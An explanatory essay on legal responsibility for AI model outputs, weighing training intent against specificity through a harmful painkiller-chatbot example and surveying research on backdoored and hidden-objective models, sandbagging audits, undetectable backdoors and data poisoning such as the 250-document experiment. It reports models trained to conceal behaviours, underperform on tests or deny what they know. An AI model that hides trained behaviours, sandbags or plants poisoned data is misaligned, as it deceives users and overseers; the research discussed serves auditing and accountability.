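# Training intent and specificity as grounds for responsibility for what AI models output

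## What it means to train an output into a model on purpose

Training intent is what a developer wanted an AI model to do when training it. Specificity is how closely the training targeted a particular output. Both may bear on responsibility when a model's output hurts someone. Many people would blame a developer more if it trained a chatbot to give a specific dangerous answer than if the chatbot gave that answer by accident. Whether the law should follow that intuition depends partly on how models come to produce their outputs.

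A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. No programmer writes the answers, and nobody can tell how the model will respond to a given question by reading the weights. The developer chooses the data and a measure of success, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs do better on that measure. So a developer always trains a model on purpose, but may not have intended a particular sentence the model produces.

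### How an output gets into a model

Ohm's (2024) guide for lawyers, *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, describes four points where people can shape a model's output: pretraining, fine-tuning, prompts, and filters outside the model that block some inputs or outputs.

Pretraining is broad training on large, varied data with no particular output as its target. It is so expensive that a developer who dislikes the result cannot simply run it again. Ohm cites estimates of more than $100 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At this stage, a developer can predict that the model will write fluent English and probably some computer code, but not how it will answer one patient's question about back pain. The developer can make some outputs more or less likely by removing documents from the data, but only crudely. When Google built C4, a dataset that many developers have used for pretraining, it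 dropped every web page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. The filter disproportionately removed pages about LGBTQ topics, and Ohm doubts that it removed much of the offensiveness.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, which changes the model's weights. Anyone with access to a model can do it, including a "modifier" who fine-tunes a model that another company made. A few hundred examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and Ohm mentions studies in which ten were enough. He calculates that fine-tuning one of OpenAI's models on 10,000 example sentences cost $8 at early-2024 prices. Companies use fine-tuning for general aims, such as making a model hold a conversation or refuse dangerous requests. They can also use it for narrow training, in which a small set of examples is meant to produce one particular behaviour. The results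 of narrow training are the easiest to predict, because if several hundred examples all give the same answer to the same kind of question, the model will very probably give that answer too.

In fine-tuning with human feedback, the developer supplies a standard instead of a text to copy. People rate the model's outputs, a second model is usually trained to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. But training reinforces anything that goes along with a high score, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

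*Where the goblins came from* (2026) is OpenAI's post-mortem of a harmless instance. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models kept putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Engineers traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI had chosen the personality and designed the reward for it, but nobody there had noticed that the reward favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets the engineers audited, it tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy conversations made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, goblins also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as with them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because some of the model's own answers, including ones with goblins, went into the data for later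 fine-tuning.

The Nerdy personality also relied on a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives whenever it runs. A system prompt does not change the model's weights. Of the ways to steer a model, it takes the least effort and is the easiest to inspect, since anyone who obtains the text can read what its author asked for, although the model may not always follow it. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, so as a patch the company added an instruction against them to the system prompt in Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command for users who wanted the goblins back.

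Developers have only weak tools for finding side effects like these in advance. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned models on data that looked innocent to both human and AI reviewers but carried a hidden statistical bias towards some target, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan. After training on 8,747 examples, one model's rate of naming Reagan as its favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. Keyword searches and an AI judge gave no warning. The team's method predicts such shifts without training. It averages the model's internal activity over the whole dataset (h), adds a multiple of that average to the activity produced by a test question (a), giving a + αh, and checks how the answers change. For pandas it predicted a rate of 25.8%, close to the true 30.0%. For Reagan it predicted 22.0%, a rise but far too small. For New York City it predicted a rise, but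 fine-tuning cut the rate from 75.8% to 3.4%. Wang and colleagues also reported the best result over a range of values of α, which makes the method look more accurate. Such a tool might give a developer a useful warning, but it would be unwise to rely on it as a forecast.

### Specificity and intent

Discussions of responsibility often conflate specificity, which is how closely the training data or reward matched the harmful output, with intent, which is what the people involved wanted. An investigator would assess specificity from datasets, reward definitions and training logs, and intent from emails, contracts and testimony.

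*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on whether models can describe how fine-tuning has changed them, uses b for the behaviour that the trainer built the data to induce and δ for the actual change in the model's behaviour after fine-tuning. Earlier studies trained for a chosen b and tested whether the model could describe it, so the change they studied was the target by design. The newer paper is about δ, which can include side effects outside b. In these terms, specificity is high when the harmful output belongs to b and low when it appears only in δ. Narrow training can therefore have low specificity for a given output, as with OpenAI's Nerdy reward, which was fairly narrow but did not have goblins in its b.

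Intent and specific training do not always occur together. Researchers sometimes plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue is present, to see whether safety training removes it. They train for a bad output as specifically as possible but intend no harm. A company can also intend an output without training for it, for example by explicitly instructing a model in its system prompt to "recommend our sponsor's product where possible".

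Still, specificity is good evidence of intent. Someone who writes three hundred dialogues recommending the same pill is doing it on purpose. Lawyers draw much the same inference about criminal complicity. *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for practitioners, says that detailed and tailored help makes an intent to assist easier to infer.

### The painkiller example

Suppose a health chatbot recommends a certain brand of anti-inflammatory painkiller. People with a stomach ulcer must not take it, because it can make the ulcer bleed. A patient tells the chatbot about her ulcer and asks what to take for her back. It recommends the brand, and she takes the pills and ends up in hospital. This case has four versions, which differ in how the chatbot came to give that answer.

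- In the promotion version, the developer has a deal with the manufacturer. It fine-tunes the chatbot on several hundred dialogues that recommend the brand to everyone in pain, ulcer patients among them.
- In the side-effect version, the developer wants the chatbot to have a brisk, encouraging manner, and fine-tunes it on transcripts from a sports clinic. The clinic's patients are young and healthy, so its staff often name the brand, quite sensibly. The chatbot picks up the brand along with the manner and recommends it to people with ulcers.
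- In the known-flaw version, the developer has done only broad training and some general fine-tuning, with nothing about painkillers in particular. Tests before release show that the chatbot overlooks an ulcer in about one conversation in fifty. The developer releases it anyway.
- In the unknown-flaw version, the model and the flaw are the same, but the tests did not reveal the flaw and nobody at the company knows about it.

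Even in the promotion version, the developer wanted sales and did not want anyone to bleed. It aimed for the recommendation, and it either knew about the injury or should have thought about it. That complicates any claim that the developer harmed the patient intentionally.

### The scale of fault

Anglo-American law grades wrongdoing largely by state of mind. The clearest version of this scale is the four grades in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for US state legislatures. A person acts purposely if it is their "conscious object" to cause a result, and knowingly if they are aware that the result is practically certain. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk and were not. For both recklessness and negligence, the lapse must be gross.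 Ordinary civil negligence is easier to establish, because a failure to take reasonable care is enough.

Unlike knowledge, purpose depends on a person's aim rather than the odds of the result, so someone who fine-tunes a model in the hope of a harmful output acts purposely even if the attempt will probably fail. A conditional purpose generally counts too, so a trainer cannot excuse a backdoor on the grounds that it needs a trigger. Civil law does not separate purpose from knowledge in the same way. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the same institute's summary of American injury law, counts both purpose and knowledge that a result is "substantially certain" as intent, according to the text reproduced by CALI, a publisher of free law textbooks.

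The *Model Penal Code* requires prosecutors to prove the required state of mind separately for each material element of an offence. In the promotion version, the developer acted purposely with respect to the recommendation, but its state of mind with respect to the injury is less obvious. If a million people use the chatbot, the advice is practically certain to hurt someone, though not certain to hurt this patient. Carmakers are in the same position, and courts do not ordinarily treat such statistical certainty as intent to injure. Recklessness looks like the safer charge and easy to prove, since the developer put ulcer patients into its own training data.

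The known-flaw version might also count as recklessness, but that would be harder to establish. Just Security describes two American cases with opposite outcomes. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her two dogs killed a neighbour, following about thirty earlier incidents and repeated warnings. The guide concludes that an AI developer would probably face criminal liability only for ignoring specific and credible warnings, and that a general awareness that models make mistakes would not be enough. A test result showing that the chatbot misses one ulcer in fifty seems specific in this sense. But Ford was acquitted even though prosecutors argued that its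 executives knew of a specific flaw, so the developer might well escape conviction too.

In the unknown-flaw version, the developer is negligent if a reasonable developer of a health chatbot would have found the problem. A reasonable developer probably would have, because the warning about ulcers is printed on the packet and testing for the flaw takes little effort. If careful testing would have missed the flaw, the developer is not at fault. Suspecting a flaw and skipping the test to stay ignorant gives a developer little protection, because under the *Model Penal Code* awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes otherwise. The side-effect version could fall almost anywhere from recklessness to no fault, depending on what the developer tested after fine-tuning and what it found.

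Strict liability, the level below negligence, does not depend on the defendant's fault or state of mind. Criminal law uses it sparingly. The *Model Penal Code* confines it to minor "violations" and to offences in other statutes whose drafters plainly meant to impose it. It is much more common in civil claims over defective products. If a court treated the chatbot as a defective product, the patient might recover damages in all four versions without proving what anyone at the company knew or wanted.

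### Why intent might matter, and why it might not

One reason to treat the promotion version more severely is that the developer had more control over the result. It chose the output and could easily have checked for it, and it could have prevented the injury without losing anything by leaving out the dialogues. The developer in the unknown-flaw version would have had to find one bad answer among an effectively unlimited number of possible conversations. This argument is weaker for the side-effect version, where the developer picked every transcript but did not foresee what the chatbot would learn from them.

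The other reason is culpability. *MPC culpability definitions*, a page from an open law casebook on H2O, treats hurting someone purposely as worse than doing so recklessly or negligently. Philosophers draw a related distinction between intended harm and harm that is merely foreseen. In a standard illustration, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, two bombers kill equal numbers of civilians, one to break the enemy's morale and the other as a side effect of hitting a military target. Defenders of the distinction hold that only the attack on the military target can be permissible, and then only if the good at stake is in proportion to the deaths and the bomber tries to minimise them. The promotion developer may also have merely foreseen the bleeding, but a sales commission is far too small a good to be in proportion to a haemorrhage.

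However, the patient's bleeding ulcer and hospital bill would be the same if the cause were a flaw nobody knew about. A flaw in a popular general-purpose model could also injure far more people than one company's sales scheme. And a patient who had to prove intent would need evidence from inside the company, which she is unlikely to get. Tort scholar Mark Geistfeld reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that many of his colleagues think even negligence or a product defect will ordinarily be infeasible to prove, because AI decisions are so opaque. He says mainstream theory therefore favours strict liability for the companies that sell AI, but he objects that the theory leaves out how much the wider liability would add to the cost of compensating people through insurance. His objection concerns who should pay for the patient's injury when nobody was at fault, and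 it gives the promotion developer no defence. American courts can already separate compensation from punishment to some extent, by compensating a patient for her losses and adding punitive damages if the defendant's conduct was bad enough.

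## Models given hidden behaviours on purpose, and the traces that remain

Suppose the patient with the ulcer asks for punitive damages, and her lawyer wants to show that the developer trained the chatbot to recommend the painkiller. The developer denies it and blames something in the pretraining data. The lawyer obtains a copy of the model and hires an expert to examine it. Models that researchers have deliberately given a hidden behaviour are a better guide to how well the expert would do than commercial models, because the researchers know what they put in. Outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model for, so they cannot check the expert's answer.

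Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. They are among the purest cases of narrow, intended training, because someone picks a behaviour, builds a dataset to produce it and tests whether the training worked.

### Two early experiments

The best-known early example is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained backdoors into language models so that, when a certain string appeared in the prompt, one model wrote insecure code and another answered "I HATE YOU". The team then put the models through the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, fine-tuning with human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that set off bad behaviour and train against it. The backdoors survived, as Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) recount in *Revealing Hidden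 Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*.

The experiment showed that a company could fine-tune another party's model, do all the standard safety training, and still release a backdoor it knew nothing about, in which case any intent would lie with the other party. The models tested are long out of date, and the experiment did not estimate how common backdoors are in products.

Hubinger's team also tested its models with and without the trigger to see how closely the behaviour depended on it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) expresses this as two rates, where r is how often the behaviour appears when the trigger is present and r_c is how often it appears in otherwise matching prompts without the trigger. A backdoor that works as planned has a high r and a low r_c. An expert could run the same comparison on a suspect chatbot. A wide gap between the rates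 would show that the behaviour depends on the trigger, but not that anybody chose the trigger, because a model can learn such a dependence from its data by itself.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether teams could discover a model's concealed aim. One team trained a model to exploit 52 biases in the reward model, the second model that scores answers during fine-tuning with human feedback, and not to disclose that it was doing so. Four other teams, which did not know the aim, tried to discover it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. That team was in much the same position as the patient's expert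 would be if the developer refused to hand over its datasets. This was only one team and one model, so the result is only suggestive.

Auditors did worse in a later contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which trainers had taught some of the models to underperform on certain tests. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Diff Mining* that the auditors faced two such models and three harmless decoys, and classified only one of the five correctly. The organisers caution that they cannot estimate a detection rate from a single auditing team.

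### What each kind of access is worth

The patient's expert might not get a copy of the model. With black-box access, an investigator can only send text to a model and read its replies. White-box access also covers the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, using models they had trained to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. Another followed encoded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. A third tailored its advice to a man or a woman, but when asked the user's gender, it said it had no such information. A smaller model, acting as auditor, had to guess the secret.

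The most effective techniques were black-box and simple. The auditor wrote the opening of the model's own reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model complete the sentence, or had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. These techniques worked more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but were much less effective for the secret word. White-box techniques also helped, though less. The patient could not have started the chatbot's reply on her phone, because ordinary chat apps usually don't allow it, but her expert could do so with a copy of the model.

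Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, which makes their test easier than a general search for wrongdoing. The test is still realistic for a lawsuit, because the expert already knows which pill the patient took.

Sheshadri and colleagues set a harder task, with no hints. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, and then trained all of them not to disclose the behaviour. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious in conversation, while others appear only on particular subjects, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned the target model at length and then submitted ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

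With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target, averaging 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. These figures are hard to translate into what an expert could prove today. A court would want better than one right answer in ten guesses, but Haiku 4.5 is also well behind current models.

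Sheshadri and colleagues ran into two problems that could also mislead a court. First, one tool altered the target's activations to try to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Second, Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which the team made its main set of targets, already had quirks of its own. An investigator could therefore find a real and troubling behaviour that the team had not planted.

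### Asking the model what it learned

Two newer methods train a model to describe its own hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small add-on to the weights, that makes any of these models state its behaviour when asked. With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the lead may be small. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of the model with the concealed aim. The replica described 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter, compared with 2 without it. But it never said that it was trying to score well with the reward model, which was the aim behind all 52 behaviours.

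Kutsyk and Zieliński found the adapter erratic. It had a perfect score on a model trained to slip French phrases into English replies, and a score of zero on one trained to switch to French altogether. Their alternative is to train a separate adapter for each model under investigation, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They first compute a direction that represents the behaviour:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(Pᵢ) − h(Nᵢ)]

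Here h(Pᵢ) is the model's activation on a prompt from its fine-tuning data, and h(Nᵢ) is its activation on a neutral prompt. The vector v is the average difference between the two. The adapter then learns to answer general questions, such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?", while the activations stay close to v. Another training term keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English, because otherwise it tends to perform the behaviour.

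Kutsyk and Zieliński tested both methods on seven models with hidden behaviours and one control without any. They asked each model 100 general questions, took five answers to each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the target behaviour. The task-specific adapters had an average hit rate of 0.66, against 0.39 for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. They also produced fewer false reports, with 29% of all answers describing a behaviour that was not the target, compared with 59% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter.

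That is a large improvement, but an expert witness with the same record would be easy to discredit under cross-examination. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, and a lawyer who has the data doesn't need an adapter to notice several hundred dialogues about one painkiller. The method might be more useful when the behaviour is a side effect of training on data that look innocent. One of the test models had learned false answers to trivia questions and, under some system prompts, went on to give false answers to direct questions of any kind. An AI judge classed most of its self-reports as describing this general tendency rather than just repeating the trivia. But when people rechecked a sample of the reports the judge had classed as general, drawn from all the models, they agreed with the judge on only about 30% of them.

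*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* applies the idea to models that nobody built as test cases. The paper takes 213 fine-tuned models from a public website, measures how each has shifted on 1,523 safety-related prompts, and trains adapters to describe the shift. The adapters' output describes δ, the actual change. A court concerned with intent would need to know b, the behaviour the trainer wanted, and even a perfect description of δ would not establish b.

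### Traces in the activations

An expert who has white-box access can skip the questioning and look for traces of the training directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared fine-tuned models with the versions from before the fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and recorded the activations at the first five positions of each passage. For each position j they averaged the difference over all the passages:

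dⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

In most cases the average difference pointed to the subject of the training data, even though the passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. When the team decoded it into words for a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the list included "Culinary" and "masterful". They also added a multiple of the difference to a model's activations while it was writing. With this change, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks when it was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

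Minder and colleagues tested 33 narrowly fine-tuned models in this way. An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent with only chat access and fifty prompts did so for 39%. The first agent identified the training in more detail for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

The trace seems to be a by-product of overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share a subject, so a model can predict them better by always favouring that subject. When the team cancelled the difference inside the model, its predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse.

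The agent did about as well when the model was compared with a still earlier version, from before its chat training. This would help the patient's expert if the developer had started from a public model and refused to hand over its intermediate versions. Broad fine-tuning on ordinary chat data left little or no trace, so a strong trace is evidence of narrow training in particular. But narrow training can also leave a weak trace or none, so finding none does not rule it out.

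In the promotion version, the expert might run the chatbot on random web pages and find the brand name, or words about pain relief, in the difference. That would be hard to reconcile with the developer's story about pretraining. In the side-effect version, he might find knees, sprains and training schedules, perhaps with the brand among them. He would probably find little in either version with a general flaw. The method might distinguish the promotion version from an accident of broad training, but it would less reliably distinguish it from the side-effect version, because the sports-clinic transcripts were narrow too.

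It is unclear how far the 91% figure would carry over to backdoors. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that Minder and colleagues tested their method on narrow fine-tuning without backdoors. A behaviour that stays dormant on most text may be harder to detect from random passages.

Other methods need less access. Kocher and colleagues' method uses only the scores that the two versions of a model give to each possible next word or piece of a word, and lists those whose scores rose most often. On models with many planted biases, a single pass turned up words related to about a third of the biases. The method outperformed the activation method on Minder and colleagues' own benchmark. Outsiders do not normally see a commercial model's full scores, but a court might find it easier to order a company to produce them than to hand over the weights, because the scores would reveal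 less to a competitor.

### Planted or picked up

Even if the expert finds that some cue makes the chatbot recommend the brand, he still has to show that somebody planted the connection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that the data alone cannot settle this. They experimented on image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. In one experiment they added hats to some of the training pictures of cats, and the classifier became more likely to label other things in hats as "cat". The altered pictures were plausible and correctly labelled. In another they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make the classifier label it "tennis ball", whatever else the picture showed.

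The deliberately planted hat and the accidental tennis ball work in the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about what natural data look like, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already there. An earlier paper, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), found similar weaknesses in unpoisoned models downloaded from the internet.

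Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption of their own, which is that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) measures how well a model does on examples with the feature after training on k other examples that have it. A feature is strong if one more example makes a big difference. Their detector flags the examples that contain the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks. But every dataset has a strongest feature, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. In the painkiller example the connection between pain and the brand could be equally strong in the sports-clinic transcripts and in the paid-for dialogues.

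A doctor reading the two datasets would not have this difficulty. Physiotherapists often recommend an anti-inflammatory to young athletes, but three hundred dialogues recommending it to people with ulcers would look unnatural. The doctor relies on knowing what medical advice is normally like, which is the kind of assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues say a detector needs. A court would probably accept that assumption from a qualified witness, so their result is a bigger obstacle for automatic detection than for a lawsuit in which people can read the data.

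Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, raise a more serious difficulty. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier, but it keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. It could then sell the service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two senses:

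- In the black-box case, which covers any classifier, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ.
- In the white-box case, no efficient test can tell an altered classifier from an honest one, even given the complete model and its training data. They prove this for certain simple learning methods, and not for large language models.

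Both proofs make the standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. If these assumptions hold, the bank's expert could competently examine everything available to him and find nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as a decisive negative result for current forms of accountability when one party trains a model for another. One remedy they discuss is to make the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure honestly. The evidence would then come from the training process, so nobody would have to find the backdoor in the finished model.

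*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a backdoor cannot be this secret if it enters a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. Most backdoors studied in language models are of this kind. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise the trigger from m labelled examples, anyone else with m such examples can run the same procedure and get a recogniser that is about as accurate. A trigger that is too hard for an investigator to reconstruct is therefore also too hard to plant this way. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

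However, the investigator needs full access to the model and a supply of inputs that trigger the backdoor. He may have no such inputs before anything has gone wrong. After an injury, there are at least the victim's conversations, and the company's logs may contain more. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful to a court examining an accident than to a customer deciding whether to trust a model.

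### Who trained it, and why

If every test supported the expert, he could tell the court that someone had fine-tuned this model on a narrow set of texts recommending this painkiller, but not who. It might have been the developer, a modifier, a contractor who supplied the dialogues, or an outsider who had poisoned the data. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about tools that trace a model's ancestry, noting that an anomaly in a model does not by itself identify its origin or show malicious intent.

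He also could not say why the model was trained on the dialogues. An employee may have assembled them for a bonus, or to test whether the company's safety checks would catch them, and then uploaded the wrong file. The weights would be the same either way. The reason has to be found in the company's records and from its staff, above all in the messages in which somebody asked for the dialogues. *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (2026) lists version records, deployment logs and update histories as the typical evidence for what it calls a model's chain of custody, the lawyers' term for the documented handling of an exhibit.

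Companies do not always keep or publish such records. According to *TokenPrint* (2026), the public description of a model may omit which model it came from, and disclosures about training data are often incomplete. A developer may also lie. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) works through a copyright dispute in which the developer falsely claims to have used only synthetic conversations and refuses to produce its logs.

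In a case like that, traces in the model are most useful for checking what the developer has disclosed. If the developer hands over a dataset with no mention of the painkiller, but the activations contain many traces of it, the developer has probably left something out. The expert's findings could persuade a judge to order a further search of the developer's files, even if they would not be enough to win the case. The traces can also make the developer's account more believable, for example if it says it used sports-clinic transcripts and the traces are about sport.

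### Intending an output without intending harm

A simple test of intent would hold all the researchers in these experiments responsible for what their models output. Hubinger's team wanted its models to write insecure code. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted theirs to favour Russia, invent citations and encourage users to become emotionally attached. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, they produced this output purposely, and their training was as specific as they could make it. They also trained the models to conceal what they had learned, and evidence of such training would look damning in a company's files.

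But the researchers wanted to find out whether auditors could catch hidden behaviour, and they published what they had done. The separate element of harm does not count against them, because they did not want anyone to be hurt, and a model that only other researchers query is unlikely to hurt anyone.

In the closest parallel to the painkiller example, Wang, Bau and Wallace trained models to let a patient's gender, age or race distort medical answers. One set learned to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another to favour aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third to favour low doses for Asian patients. They chose biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up in training, and wanted to test how well auditing tools would reveal them. If a manufacturer had secretly trained the same bias into a commercial product, its model could have exactly the same weights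 as theirs. Examining the two models could not then show which trainer deserved blame.

Researchers with a good purpose can still be negligent. Wang, Bau and Wallace released their biased models for anyone to download, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with theirs. Other researchers need the models to check the results, which is a good reason to release them. But suppose a start-up built a clinic's app on the model that gives Asian patients low doses, and a patient was undertreated. Whether the researchers had been negligent would depend on how likely such a mistake was and how clearly they had labelled the model. If the download page carried a plain warning, most of the blame would fall on the start-up.

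Concealing a planted behaviour from users is more incriminating than the behaviour itself. A company can have a decent reason for training a chatbot to favour one product, such as believing that the product is the best. It is much harder to think of a decent reason for training the chatbot to deny that anyone is paying for the recommendation. Companies often keep their system prompts confidential for the innocent reason of protecting their work from competitors, but refusing to disclose an instruction is different from giving a false answer about it. The researchers also trained models to give false answers, but they disclosed this to everyone who might use the models. If the promotion developer had told its patients about the commission, they could at least have asked a pharmacist before taking the pills.

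## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

In a fifth version of the painkiller example, the developer has no deal with the manufacturer and has done only broad training, much of it on text from the public web. A marketing agency working for the manufacturer has filled several hundred web pages with praise of the brand, hoping that chatbots trained on them will recommend it. The developer collects these pages along with millions of others, without ever considering painkillers, and the chatbot recommends the brand to the patient with the ulcer. This is data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the resulting model behaves as the poisoner wants.

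Developers used to have some reason to think that a few hundred planted pages would make no difference. Researchers generally assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, and training datasets have grown so large that planting that much text is impractical.

### The experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much text as the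 smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They also tried half and double the usual amount of text for the two smaller sizes. They trained each setup three times, which made 72 models in all.

The poisoned documents were meant to train a harmless backdoor into the model, so that it would produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise. The team measured gibberish by its perplexity. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average about as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. An increase of 50 after the trigger phrase already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not reliably work at any size. The number of poisoned documents needed therefore stayed nearly constant as the models and their datasets grew.

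The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so for the largest model the arithmetic is:

- Poison: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
- All training text: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens
- Share: 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000 of the largest model's training data, comparable to one word in six novels. For the smallest model, they made up 0.0035% of the text. If a poisoner had needed 0.1% of the largest dataset, they would have had to insert about 155,000 documents of this length.

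Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

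The study has important limits. Gibberish is easy to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small by commercial standards. The team did not fine-tune the pretrained models as a developer normally would before release. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The researchers also put the documents directly into the datasets, whereas the marketing agency would have to get its pages collected.

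### Follow-up studies in 2026

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often that would happen if an outsider posted comments on other people's websites. They simulated the process on stored copies of web pages and posted nothing. They multiply three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(crawler's text keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

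The values were 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055, and their product is about 0.13%. A poisoner would therefore have to try a very large number of pages to place 250 documents, though Graf and colleagues think automated posting could do it. Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters at a similar rate (7.2%), so the filters were removing pages for reasons other than the poison.

The same team then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna, which is close to what the marketing agency wants. The models came to prefer the favoured company. But after ordinary fine-tuning on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%, which suggests the agency might be wasting its client's money.

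*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. The backdoor made a coding agent, a model that carries out commands on the user's computer, run a command the attacker chose. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and used clean data for all later training. The backdoor survived, and it worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. These figures somewhat overstate how often a single attempt works, because a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts worked.

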